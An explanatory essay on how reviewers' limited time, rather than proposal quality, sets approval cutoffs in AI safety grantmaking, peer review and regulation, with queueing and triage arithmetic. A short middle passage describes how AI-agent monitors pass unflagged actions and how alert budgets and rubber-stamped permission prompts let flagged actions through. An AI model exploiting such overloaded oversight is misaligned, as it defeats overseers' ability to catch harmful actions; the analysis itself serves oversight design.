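# When reviewers' capacity, not the quality of proposals, sets the bar in AI safety oversight

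## What does it mean for reviewers' capacity to set the bar?

AI safety work relies on grantmakers to choose which projects to fund, raters to compare language models' answers, auditors to probe AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and analysts to read incident reports. Any of these reviewers can receive more than they have time to examine, and then what gets through depends on their time as well as on the quality of what they receive. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) gives an example from two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. The organisation regularly turned down proposals that plausibly deserved money, or left them too long in the queue, mostly because it had too few grantmakers to evaluate them.

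An applicant who receives such a refusal cannot tell which of two cutoffs led to it. Under a *merit bar*, a case (a proposal, a paper, an AI system's action, a report or anything else that comes up for judgement) passes if it is good enough to deserve approval, however many other cases there are. Under a *capacity bar*, the cutoff depends on how many cases the reviewers can examine, so it moves when the volume of work or the number of staff changes. One way to find out which bar is operating is to ask whether the same case would have passed with half as many other cases, or with twice as many reviewers. If it would have failed in both situations, it was refused under a merit bar.

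Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work included both a merit bar and a capacity bar. The funder set no minimum or maximum number of grants and intended to support every application above the programme's general funding bar. It also warned that it might have to stop taking applications if it lacked the staff to evaluate them properly. On 25 January 2026 it closed the programme so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps in the field themselves. A proposal that would have won a grant a week earlier could no longer be submitted to the programme.

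Capacity is partly a choice. Coefficient Giving could have kept the programme open by hiring, by investigating less carefully, or by dropping the search for gaps, though the choice to close may well have been right. An economist might therefore object that "we had no time" means "this was not worth our time", which is a judgement of merit. But that judgement is about the whole pile of proposals and changes with the pile's size. Nobody has yet examined the particular proposal, so an outstanding one in a mediocre pile is treated like the rest.

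### Money, hours and skill

A reviewing body can run short of money or slots to award, time to examine cases, or the skill to judge them. People often confuse these limits, but any one of them can limit the body's work on its own. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 30 of which deserve a grant of $100,000 each, and its staff need ten hours to review each proposal properly.

If the staff have 1,000 hours and $2 million, they can read every proposal and find all 30 good ones but pay for only 20, so money is the limit. With $5 million but only 400 hours, they can read only 40 proposals. If they pick those 40 at random, they find 12 of the good ones and leave $3.8 million unspent, on average, so time is the limit. With $5 million and 1,000 hours but nobody who understands hardware security, the subject of ten of the good proposals, they read everything and still reject those ten because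 they can't tell them from the bad ones.

The test separates these situations if one applies both halves. The table shows how many deserving proposals win a grant.

| What is scarce | As things stand | Half as many proposals | Twice as many reviewers, same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 20 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 20 of 30 |
| Hours | 12 of 30 | 12 of 15 | 24 of 30 |
| Skill | 20 of 30 | 10 of 15 | 20 of 30 |

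Doubling the number of reviewers helps only when their time is short, but halving the number of proposals also helps when money is short, so that change alone cannot show that reviewers' capacity sets the bar. A limit on slots works like a limit on money. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a mathematical model of AI research and peer review, treats such a limit simply. If *D* papers would otherwise be accepted and there is room for only *K*, it multiplies every paper's chance of acceptance by *K*/*D*, a fraction that does not include the number of reviewers.

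At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), money has recently limited the number of grants, and more peer reviewers would not have increased it. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) puts the success rate for research project grants at 13.0%, down from 18.5% a year earlier. Applications rose by 12.9%, to 62,592, while awards fell by 20.5%, to 8,161. The fall in awards had the larger effect, since the success rate would still have dropped to 14.7% if applications had stayed at their 2024 level. Awards fell even though total spending on these grants rose by 3%. The agency attributes this partly to paying for more grants in full at the outset, which uses up a budget faster. In a post on early-career researchers, NIH (2026) describes a rule, in force from June 2025, that reserved half of the remaining money for new grants paid in full at the outset.

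AI safety philanthropy seems to be short of grantmakers rather than money. Muehlhauser (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit unspent for another year.

A shortage of skill is harder to see from outside, because reviewers who cannot judge a case still produce verdicts. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026), which models what journals vouch for once AI makes papers easy to produce, mentions a journal founded by autonomous AI research agents. Referees there who saw only a paper's text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The sample is small, but referees who flag flawed and corrected papers about equally often cannot reliably tell them apart, and more time with the same text would hardly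 help.

All of these limits appear in the records of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that space in the venue played a negligible role in decisions. Time did affect them, because the chairs checked many papers whose outcome did not fit their scores but could not check them all. The chairs also concede that existing reviewers may lack the background for newer topics.

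*Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the point about space. It argues that machine-learning conferences may reject many borderline papers purely because the venue is full, and cites public complaints about this from NeurIPS senior area chairs, who oversee decisions on large batches of papers. Choosing which good papers to drop also takes work, so a shortage of slots can leave people short of time. NeurIPS had 195 senior area chairs for 15,671 papers in 2024, about 80 each, and 199 for 21,575 in 2025, about 108 each. Zhong argues that under this pressure the chairs rely on reviewers' numerical scores instead of reading the papers. That is easy to believe with so many papers per chair, though Zhong infers it from the workload and does not measure what the chairs did.

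### Triage and its mistakes

*Review load* is the amount of work that arrives per reviewer in a given period. When it is too heavy for everything to get a full review, organisations commonly use *triage*, a quick first sort that decides which cases get one. Triage relies on *screening signals*, information that is quick to assess, such as a short summary, a track record or an automated score. Coefficient Giving used triage in its governance programme. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, on which the funder suggested they spend no more than an hour. Staff read it mainly for a plausible strategy, a track record and good strategic judgement. Applicants who passed then wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours. At journals and conferences, an editor or organiser can reject a paper without full review, which is called *desk rejection*.

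Any such sort can make two kinds of error. A *false rejection* turns away a case that deserved to pass, and a *false approval* passes one that did not. If the AI agents' journal had rejected every flagged draft and accepted the rest, the ten corrected drafts that were flagged would have been false rejections, and the five flawed drafts that were not flagged would have been false approvals.

The usefulness of a signal depends as much on what it measures as on how accurate it is. Bichler and Gopal distinguish checking whether a paper is correct, which AI increasingly does at scale, from judging whether it is original and important, which needs scarce expert attention. A fast check for errors can remove fabricated results but still leave experts to review every sound but trivial paper. In their model, the value of sorting by significance, relative to checking for errors, depends mainly on the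 ratio of trivial to flawed papers submitted. An organisation that automates the wrong check may therefore save its reviewers very little time.

Full reviews also produce both kinds of mistake. Part of any reviewer's score reflects the reviewer or chance rather than the case. This *review noise* exists even when reviewers have all the time they want, so disagreement among reviewers doesn't by itself show that they are overloaded.

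Applicants also do some of the sorting through *self-screening*, which means deciding for themselves whether a case is worth submitting. This takes none of the reviewers' time. Zhong observes that machine-learning conferences give authors little reason to self-screen, because submitting an unready paper, or resubmitting a rejected one without fixing its critical flaws, has essentially no immediate downside.

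### What happens to a case that nobody examines

Every reviewing system has a *default outcome*, which is what happens to a case that nobody reviews properly. In grantmaking the default is refusal, because a funder does not fund proposals it never gets round to reviewing.

When an AI agent is already at work, its actions are often approved by default. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model reads the completed sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents and sends suspicious ones to people. Any action the monitor doesn't flag stands. The people who review such a monitor's warnings can examine only a limited number in a given period, called their *alert budget*. If the monitor raises more warnings than that, some go unread, and the actions they flagged stand too.

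The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Premarket Notification 510(k)* sets out the US route to market for medical devices that closely resemble ones already on sale. A manufacturer may not sell such a device until the FDA sends a letter clearing it, usually within 90 days. Cases still waiting for review form a *backlog*, which grows as long as cases arrive faster than reviewers can finish them. Suppose that reviewers can give 100 hours a week and that cases needing 120 hours arrive each week. After a year the reviewers are 1,040 hours behind, and a new case waits more than ten weeks for its turn. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where losses are high, recommends a firm cap on reviewing hours because it keeps review substantive. The cap does not keep the queue short, so the institution must regulate what comes in, ration reviews by quota or lottery, or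 accept a growing backlog.

Subject matter does not determine what happens when a reviewer does not respond. The FDA makes device manufacturers wait for its answer but lets drug trials begin without one. Under section 312.40 of the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, an application to test a new drug in people takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a hold.

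Reviewers can also avoid the default by deciding every case but giving each one less attention. No queue forms, so the usual statistics do not show the shortage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests a programming agent makes for permission to act in its manual mode. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

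Because the number of requests varied between sessions, the decline is more informative about load than the overall error rate is. However, long sessions may differ from short ones in other ways, and Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check. Users also reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do not approve everything by reflex.

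### Who pays for the shortage

Who is harmed by a shortage of reviewers depends on what happens to the cases they can't read. If unread cases fail, applicants lose, along with anyone their work would have helped, and the funder may not notice because it never sees what those projects would have achieved. If unread cases pass, the harm falls on whoever is exposed to the bad ones, such as the volunteers in a drug trial. If a medical device waits in a queue for review, the manufacturer loses sales, and patients go without a useful device or are spared a harmful one. If reviewers rush, they approve some bad cases and reject some good ones, and the people who suffer from these errors may believe that somebody looked carefully.

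These groups differ in how well they can complain. A manufacturer with a device in the queue knows how long it has been there and has reason to press the agency for a decision. A trial volunteer cannot know that a reviewer ran out of time on day 30. The FDA considered this difficulty when commenters on its trial rules asked it to delay holds until sponsors had met the responsible official or exhausted their appeals. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations, Part 3* answers that the hold procedure suits a process that "gives reviewers little time to decide whether proposed studies should begin". When a proposal is approved unless reviewers object, they need a quick way to stop it.

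### The AI safety settings and the sources of evidence

Four kinds of reviewing matter most for AI safety. Grantmakers decide which research and policy projects get money, with refusal as the default. Human raters steer *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that they prefer. They typically give a verdict on each answer in front of them, so they tend to rush when time is short. Auditors look for danger in AI models and their behaviour, and an auditor with a few weeks must choose what to examine. Incident reports describe past failures, and if nobody reads them, the causes may remain. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same shortage to spread across the economy. They argue that once machines do most of the work cheaply, people's capacity to verify it becomes the binding limit on growth.

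Much AI safety review happens in private. Funders seldom publish the proposals they refuse, and AI developers disclose only part of what their monitors and auditors find. Peer review and regulation leave far better records. NeurIPS counts its papers, reviewers and acceptances, NIH counts its applications and awards, and regulators work to legal deadlines. Researchers can use these records to follow decisions as workloads rise and fall, which they need to do to test whether capacity sets the bar. A study in which two panels with the same workload disagree about the same papers shows that review is noisy, but not whether the panels would have disagreed less with half the work.

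Conclusions about journals and regulators also need to be applied carefully to AI safety oversight. An author rejected by one journal can try another, but an applicant rejected by the largest AI safety funder has fewer alternatives. If a reviewer overlooks an AI agent's action, that action may be irreversible by the time anyone reads the log.

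## How does a shortage of reviewing time change who gets through?

A shortage of reviewing time usually shows up first as a queue. Suppose *A* cases arrive each week, a proper review takes *h* hours, and the reviewers have *H* hours a week between them. Whenever *A* × *h* is larger than *H*, the backlog grows by the difference every week. In the earlier example, 120 hours of work arrive each week for reviewers who have 100 hours, so the backlog grows by 20 hours a week. No institution can let this go on forever, so eventually something else changes.

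When reviewers have time for only five-sixths of the work, the institution may close its intake, as Coefficient Giving did in January 2026. It may also raise the cutoff and review only five cases in every six, or give 50 minutes to cases that need an hour. Or applicants may tire of waiting and stop coming, until arrivals have fallen by a sixth. Any of these would bring the workload back within capacity, as would hiring a fifth more reviewers. But they affect different applicants. Closing the intake shuts out late applicants regardless of quality, while a higher cutoff shuts out cases that look weak at a glance. Shorter reviews expose every applicant to more mistakes. Long waits drive away applicants with other options, who may well be the strongest.

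Queues also form when reviewers can keep up on average, because cases arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average number of cases waiting or under review is *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. That makes 4 cases at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Keeping reviewers busy nearly all the time therefore creates a long queue, and the pressure to raise the cutoff or rush reviews begins well before the work exceeds the hours available.

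### Where the cutoff falls

Suppose the institution raises the cutoff. *N* cases arrive, each gets a quick score (the screening signal), and reviewers fully examine the *K* cases with the highest scores. A share *K*/*N* gets through triage, so the cutoff is the score that a fraction 1 − *K*/*N* of the cases fall below, which statisticians call the (1 − *K*/*N*) quantile. If the scores follow a normal distribution with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

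cutoff = *m* + *s* × Φ⁻¹(1 − *K*/*N*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations above the average. How good a case must be to deserve approval appears nowhere in the formula.

The editors-in-chief of the International Journal of Public Health describe such a cutoff in *Desk Rejection Decisions* (2026). When the journal was funded by subscriptions, its managing editor told the editor on duty each month how many submissions could go to peer review. The number could be as low as 3% to 10% of expected submissions, which put the cutoff between the 90th and 97th percentiles. This limit came from a yearly quota of articles, not a shortage of referees, but an editor who can send only five papers in a hundred to review has to choose the same way in either case.

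An invented example shows roughly how many good cases such a cutoff loses. A funder receives 1,000 proposals and can fully review 125. Its screening signal correlates at 0.5 with the proposals' true quality. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average and follow normal distributions. How many of the 100 best proposals get a full review?

The funder reviews the top 12.5% of signals, so the cutoff is Φ⁻¹(0.875) = 1.15. The 100 best proposals are those with a quality above Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. A correlation of 0.5 means that

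signal = 0.5 × quality + 0.866 × luck,

where luck is an independent normal variable and 0.866, the square root of 1 − 0.5², keeps the signal's standard deviation at 1. A proposal of quality *θ* therefore passes triage with probability Φ((0.5*θ* − 1.15)/0.866), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a percentile. The 100 best have an average quality of 1.755, and a proposal of exactly that quality passes with a probability of 37.6%. Averaging over all 100, some of which are much better than 1.755, gives 37.9%. About 38 of the best 100 get a full review, then, and the funder turns away the other 62 after a glance.

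If submissions double to 2,000, with the same mix of good and bad, and the funder still has time for 125 reviews, the cutoff rises to Φ⁻¹(0.9375) = 1.53. The same calculation then gives 23.0%.

| | 1,000 proposals | 2,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 125 | 125 |
| Cutoff, in standard deviations above average | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Proposals in the best tenth | 100 | 200 |
| Best-tenth proposals fully reviewed | 38 (37.9%) | 46 (23.0%) |
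| Best-tenth proposals turned away in triage | 62 | 154 |
| Share of full reviews spent on the best tenth | 30% | 37% |

Industrial psychologists have long used this arithmetic for hiring tests. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to a statistical software package, traces it to a 1939 paper by Taylor and Russell, who asked what proportion of the people an employer selects will succeed. The last row of the table gives the equivalent proportion for proposals. The percentages two rows above it measure what Waller, in *Estimate the parameters of the Taylor-Russell function*, calls sensitivity, the chance that a qualified candidate gets through. After the doubling, the first measure rises and the second falls. A funder that looked only at the proposals it had reviewed would conclude that the doubling had helped, since more of them were excellent. But for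 an applicant with a proposal two standard deviations above average, better than about 98% of the rest, the chance of a full review would have fallen from 43% to 27%.

If the newcomers are weaker than the original applicants, the funder does worse on both measures. Suppose the extra 1,000 proposals are on average one standard deviation worse. Some still get high signals by luck, which raises the cutoff to 1.33, so about 30 of the original best 100 get a full review instead of 38. The funder would need either 250 reviews or a screening signal with a correlation of about 0.75 to get back to 38% after the first kind of doubling.

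The normal distribution is an assumption, but the counts in the table depend only on how the ranking by signal matches the ranking by quality. If a few proposals are worth far more than all the others, as many people believe is true of research, the same 154 proposals go unread but the loss is larger.

Triage often consists of several quick tests instead of a single score, and then the cutoff can rise without anybody deciding to raise it. In an example from the software guide, two tests each pass half the candidates, and their results have a correlation of 0.3. Just under 30% of candidates pass both. A busy office that adds another reasonable-looking requirement may therefore reject far more proposals than it meant to.

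### Applicants decide whether to try

So far the number of proposals has come from outside. In fact applicants look at their chances before they apply, and those chances depend on how the reviewers work. Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, built the standard model of this. Each potential applicant has a project of some merit and knows what it is. Applying costs *c*, mainly time, and winning brings a private benefit *v*. The reviewers see merit only through a noisy signal, and they give grants to the highest signals until a fixed budget *B* runs out. Two conditions then determine who applies and who wins:

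- The weakest person who applies has a chance of winning equal to *c*/*v*. Anyone with a lower chance would lose by applying, and anyone with a higher chance gains.
- The applicants' chances of winning add up to *B*, so the funder spends exactly its budget.

The ratio *c*/*v* can be large or small. Adda and Ottaviani cite a survey of astronomers and psychologists who applied to US science agencies, in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal. Someone who values a grant at 1,000 hours of work should apply only if their chance of winning is above 11.6%. If applying took one hour, a chance above 0.1% would be enough.

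The main result is that noisier evaluation brings in more applications. Suppose the reviewers' signal becomes noisier and the funder adjusts its acceptance standard to keep the weakest applicant's chance of winning at *c*/*v*. Outcomes then depend less on merit, so every stronger applicant has a lower chance than before. Fewer people win, and some of the budget is left over. To spend it, the funder must lower the standard, which raises the weakest applicant's chance above *c*/*v* and makes it worthwhile for people with still weaker projects to apply.

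This argument depends on the fixed budget. If the funder instead used a merit bar, holding its standard constant and funding everyone above it, more noise could raise or lower the number of applications. With symmetric noise, it attracts people when a less-than-even chance is enough to justify the effort (*c*/*v* below one half) and deters them when only a better-than-even chance is. A limit on awards rules out the deterrent effect. Applicants' uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people who are less sure of their own merit apply less.

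Applicants seem to respond to their chances. In 2009 the US stimulus bill gave NIH an extra $8.97 billion for research grants. NIH spent about a fifth of it on proposals it had narrowly rejected and announced competitions for the rest. Applications to those competitions rose so much that the success rate fell despite the extra money. The model predicts this drop when the distribution of merit has a long upper tail.

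Adda and Ottaviani tested the effect of noise itself using data from the European Research Council (ERC), which divides its budget among panels in proportion to the applications each receives. Until 2014, panels competed for money only within their own domain, such as the life sciences. Afterwards they competed with every other panel, and funding rose by 60% for the social sciences and humanities and fell by 20% for the life sciences. The researchers used reviewers' grades at the Research Council of Norway to measure how noisy each field's evaluations were. An increase of one standard deviation in noise was associated with an increase of 0.4 standard deviations in both applications and budget share.

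This is good evidence that noise attracts applicants, because the reform changed the stakes for all fields at once and the noise measure came from another funder. But it is not evidence about reviewing load, because social scientists disagree more about proposals than physicists do for reasons that have little to do with how busy they are. The effect is also likely to be larger at the ERC than at a funder with a fixed budget, because ERC fields that attract more applications also receive more money.

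When one panel judges several fields together, fields that are hard to judge are at a disadvantage. Careful reviewers who know they have poor information about a proposal score it close to the average. Scores in these fields therefore bunch in the middle, and few reach a high cutoff, however many excellent projects there are. Adda and Ottaviani point to NIH, where panels that judge basic and clinical research together fund a higher share of the basic research, which reviewers find easier to agree on. If scores are normally distributed, the disadvantage grows as the cutoff rises, so a shortage of reviewing time that raises the cutoff would make it worse.

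### Heavier loads and noisier reviews

Adda and Ottaviani treat the noise in their model as given. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, apply the model to journals and let the noise depend on reviewers' workload. An elite journal can publish a share *k* of all the papers in a field, and the rest go to a less selective journal. Authors have only a rough idea of how good their own papers are. The same two conditions hold: the least promising submission has a *c*/*v* chance of acceptance, and acceptances add up to *k*.

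In this model, the capacity *k* is the number of publication slots, which is set by the publisher or by how much readers can take in, not by reviewers' time. In the basic version, the journal sends every submission out for review, so reviewing time matters only through its effect on the accuracy of the reviews. The model therefore describes reviewers who hurry, while the worked example with 125 reviews describes reviewers who do a few cases well and ignore the rest.

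In one of their examples, the journal has room for 20% of all papers, submitted or not, publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, and authors and reviewers judge papers equally well. Solving the two conditions with those values shows that about 55% of authors submit and the journal accepts 37% of what it receives. If the standard deviation of the reviewers' errors doubles, nearly two thirds of authors submit and the acceptance rate drops to about 31%. The journal publishes as many papers as before, but its reviewers have a fifth more papers to review. If instead the reviews stay equally accurate and publication becomes worth ten times the cost of submitting, about 74% of authors submit.

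Bergstrom and Gross then let the number of submissions affect the accuracy of reviews. Editors prefer to ask their most accurate reviewers. When more papers arrive, editors must either ask those reviewers to do more or invite less accurate ones, and either way the reviews get noisier. Noisier reviews encourage more authors to take a chance on submitting, which adds to the load again. Any outside pressure to submit, such as universities giving more weight to publication in top journals, therefore raises the load more than it would if accuracy stayed constant. A temporary surge also takes longer to subside, because the noise it created keeps attracting submissions after the original cause has gone.

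Each extra round of submissions is usually smaller than the one before, so the system settles at a higher load with worse reviews. In a preprint of the paper, Bergstrom and Gross (2025) note that submissions could in principle grow until every author submits every paper, but they think this unlikely under reasonable assumptions.

The ERC evidence supports half of this loop. The other half, that a heavier load makes decisions noisier, rests on a plausible argument about editors. Hospitals provide some evidence for it because their load varies. In *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2020) used records of more than 350,000 visits to an emergency department, where physicians decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. They found that physicians made more errors in these decisions when the department was congested. Referees' work differs in many ways, above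 all because they can put a paper off until next month, but the result makes it easier to accept that load adds noise to their decisions too.

Rejected papers add to the reviewing load when authors can submit them elsewhere. If several journals are equally good, some rejected papers return to the same reviewers through a different journal. Accurate reviews would lead some authors to give up, but authors learn little from noisy reviews, so they reasonably keep submitting. Bergstrom and Gross consider an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can resubmit without limit. Then only authors whose papers belong in the top share *k* submit anything, and all of those papers are eventually published. The reviewers' judgements don't select among the submitted papers, and serve only to produce enough rejections to deter everyone else from submitting.

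An editor can reduce reviewers' workload through desk rejection. Bergstrom and Gross add this to the single-journal model by giving the editor a rough signal of each paper's quality. In their numerical example, reviewers have less to read, authors waste fewer submissions and the journal publishes better papers. These benefits shrink as the editor's signal gets worse. This is the same kind of triage as in the worked example, but it also deters some weak submissions because their authors expect a desk rejection.

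### Does the quality of what gets through fall?

The models do not imply that overloaded reviewers must let through worse work. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, noisier reviews could raise or lower the average quality of published papers, and in the preprint they report the same ambiguity when the rewards of publication increase. The journal's acceptance threshold may also move in either direction.

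Noisier reviews are worse at picking out the best papers among those submitted, but the extra submissions include some very good papers that their authors had underrated and the journal would otherwise never have seen. The journal does best with few submissions when authors know the quality of their papers well, but gains from seeing more when referees know better. In a young field such as AI safety, many grant applicants are new and may misjudge their own ideas badly, so discouraging applications could do more harm than it would in an established science. That is an inference from the model, and nobody seems to have measured it.

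*A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* (2019) describes another model, a simulation by Tan and colleagues, in which more submissions improve a journal up to a saturation level and make it worse beyond that. This fits the worked example, where a doubling raised the share of excellent proposals among those reviewed because the reviews stayed as careful as before. That gain can disappear once reviewers start to hurry.

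The effect on authors and reviewers is less doubtful. Noisier reviewing leaves both worse off in the model, because authors have more failed submissions and reviewers have more to read. In the numerical example, adding competing journals gives readers better papers but also leaves authors and reviewers worse off. Average quality is also a narrow measure. It leaves out delay, as Bergstrom and Gross acknowledge, and good work that was never accepted anywhere. A funder's portfolio can look excellent even when 154 equally good proposals have not been read.

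In both models, a project's quality is also fixed before the applicant decides whether to submit. In practice, applicants choose how much effort to put in. If they expect a hurried reader, they may polish the summary and neglect the rest, which would lower quality in a way that neither model includes.

### The price of a reviewer's hour

There is a good case for letting capacity set the bar, because when reviewers spend an hour on one proposal, they have less time for the others. A proposal deserves a full review only if the expected gain from a better decision is greater than the expected gain from spending those hours on other proposals.

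Suppose a funder will refuse a proposal unless somebody reviews it. There is a 10% chance that a review would show it to be worth funding, and funding it would then do $200,000 more good than the next best use of the money. The expected gain from the review is $20,000, so a ten-hour review is worth doing as long as an hour spent on other proposals yields less than $2,000. When more proposals arrive, some are better candidates for review than those already in the pile, so an hour spent on other proposals yields more. Some proposals that would have merited a review last year no longer do. On this view, moving the cutoff with volume is good management, and reading every proposal regardless of volume is a mistake.

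Under the rule, a review has no value if it cannot change the decision. Reviewers don't need to spend ten hours on a proposal that the funder would certainly accept or reject, however important it is. They should spend their time on proposals whose outcome is in doubt and whose stakes are high, which are not always the ones with the highest screening signal.

Leaving a case unread can also be better than reading it badly. In an appendix to the preprint, Bergstrom and Gross calculate the value of a review to a journal that would otherwise reject everything. Suppose that 20 papers in 100 are suitable, and that publishing an unsuitable paper does as much harm as publishing a suitable one does good. A reviewer who misjudges 10% of papers of each kind lets through 18 suitable papers and 8 unsuitable ones, a net gain of 10. If haste raises the error rate to 20%, the reviewer lets through 16 of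 each, and the journal gains nothing over rejecting all 100 unread.

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, worked out the corresponding rule for a queue. An examiner sorts customers into two types by running a series of imperfect tests on each while others wait. The best policy is to keep testing while the belief about a customer's type lies within a certain interval, where it is too uncertain to settle the classification. Under certain conditions this interval narrows as the queue grows, so the examiner should accept less certainty. It also narrows when customers in general are harder to tell apart, even though hard cases need more tests. This is presumably because everyone still in the queue will need more tests too, which makes each further test on the current customer a greater burden on the others. Sometimes the examiner should even classify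 a customer against the evidence of the tests, though none of these results hold when nobody is waiting.

The argument is sound if the number of reviewing hours is fixed, but an institution may be able to add more. If an extra hour of review improves decisions by $2,000 and a qualified reviewer costs $150 an hour, the institution should keep hiring until an extra hour is worth no more than it costs. Until then, its refusals reflect its staffing more than the merits of the proposals it refused. Muehlhauser's remark that one missing grantmaker leaves millions of dollars unspent suggests a similar gap in AI safety, although good reviewers take time to find and train. Journals are in a worse position because they traditionally do not pay referees and so cannot attract more with higher wages.

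Reviewing time is also overused when whoever requests it doesn't bear the full burden. Journals draw on a common pool of referees. Each journal gets the whole benefit of a review it requests, but the referee's fatigue also affects the others, so each sends out too many papers. In the appendix model, a journal with its own referees stops adding them when one more wouldn't improve its decisions. As more journals share a pool, they approach the point where the average referee adds nothing and peer review as a whole no longer benefits them. Several funders that consult the same few outside experts could end up in the same position.

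A funder can estimate the gain from a review only from the screening signal, and triage gives it no way to discover that the signal is wrong. If staff underrate a certain kind of proposal, they never review or fund one, so they never see one succeed, and the error lasts as long as the shortage does. Reviewing a few rejected proposals at random would expose the error, but staff who rely on the mistaken estimate will expect to gain little from those reviews.

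When cases pass by default, a reviewer can correctly calculate what is best for the institution and still make the wrong decision for everyone else. A company that can review only a limited number of alerts may sensibly ignore one that is probably false, given what its reviewers' time is worth to it. If the action turns out to be harmful, much of the damage may fall on people whose losses the company didn't count.

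People are not very good at applying the rule. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (2023) tested this with a laboratory task in which further tests improved a diagnosis but could lengthen the queue. Participants stopped testing too soon when the queue was short and delay mattered little, and too late when it was long. They adjusted in the right direction but not by enough, so their diagnoses were less accurate and congestion was worse than under the best policy.

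## Do AI safety funders turn down good proposals for lack of time?

Some funders say they do, though none gives a number. Hazell regularly saw it happen at Coefficient Giving, and found it especially hard to refuse people when the real reason was a lack of staff time. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also awards grants, says in *Grantmaking* that it considers only researchers nominated by experts because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. Researchers without a nomination cannot apply, however good their ideas. FAR.AI has money to give from a $12 million grant it received from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy.

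Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a smaller grants programme that covers AI safety among many other causes. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he told the 612 unsuccessful applicants, out of 654, that many of them had great ideas. He said he could not fund some because he and his evaluators could not examine them in enough depth, and others because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money. This is weaker evidence of a shortage of time, because examining a proposal in more depth can require more expertise as well as more hours. Alexander may also have given this reason partly to be kind to applicants whose ideas he thought were poor.

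Hazell estimated that in March 2026 the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring roles. Hazell described this as a 20-minute estimate made with low confidence. The same people directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026. At $1 billion, each of the 30 to 60 would direct $17 million to $33 million. They also do work other than reviewing proposals. About a third of Hazell's time went on tasks such as advising grantees and hiring, and some of the rest went on *active grantmaking*, in which a funder works out what the field lacks and looks for somebody to start it.

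Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

Both were recruiting, which gave them reason to exaggerate what the next hire would achieve. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs at Coefficient Giving, and Hazell, who had just left it for a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation, was urging readers to apply for jobs at any of several funders. But turning away good work is embarrassing for a funder, and Hazell added in a comment that Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. It seems safe to believe that such refusals happen. How much good work is lost this way is harder to know, because Hazell called the proposals only "plausibly" good enough, and nobody had time to check.

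### Coefficient Giving's open call

The call for AI governance proposals is better evidence than either post because Coefficient Giving wrote it for applicants, not job-seekers. Besides the warning about staff described earlier, the call shows that the difficulty of reviewing affected the bar. Coefficient Giving held requests for unrestricted support to a higher standard than requests for a specific project, partly because they are more complex to assess. When it weighed a project's value against the resources it would use, it counted the time the project would take from "evaluators or collaborators". Two equally valuable projects could therefore face different standards because one was harder to check. Reviewers' time helped set this bar, but it is still a merit bar because it need not move with the number of applications.

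The funder preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. It wanted other funders to make the smaller grants, but let people apply for less if those funders had refused them. It did not plan to give feedback on most of the short first-stage applications, again to save staff time.

Coefficient Giving closed the call to free staff for finding gaps, and did not say that applications had overwhelmed them. Muehlhauser later wrote that the team had to close it to make this change, but would rather have had enough staff to keep it open and look for gaps too. So with more grantmakers, the call would have stayed open, as one would expect if reviewers' capacity set the bar. Some people who missed the call could presumably reach the funder by another route or seek funding elsewhere, and Coefficient Giving has not said how many good proposals it expected to lose.

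Whether the closure was a mistake depends on what the staff did with the time it freed. By September 2026 the funder, Coefficient Giving, had launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects on problems "that no one owns".

### The UK Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute runs with companies, charities and other governments, has published more figures than most funders. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about 94% of the rejections came at the first stage, based on a short form.

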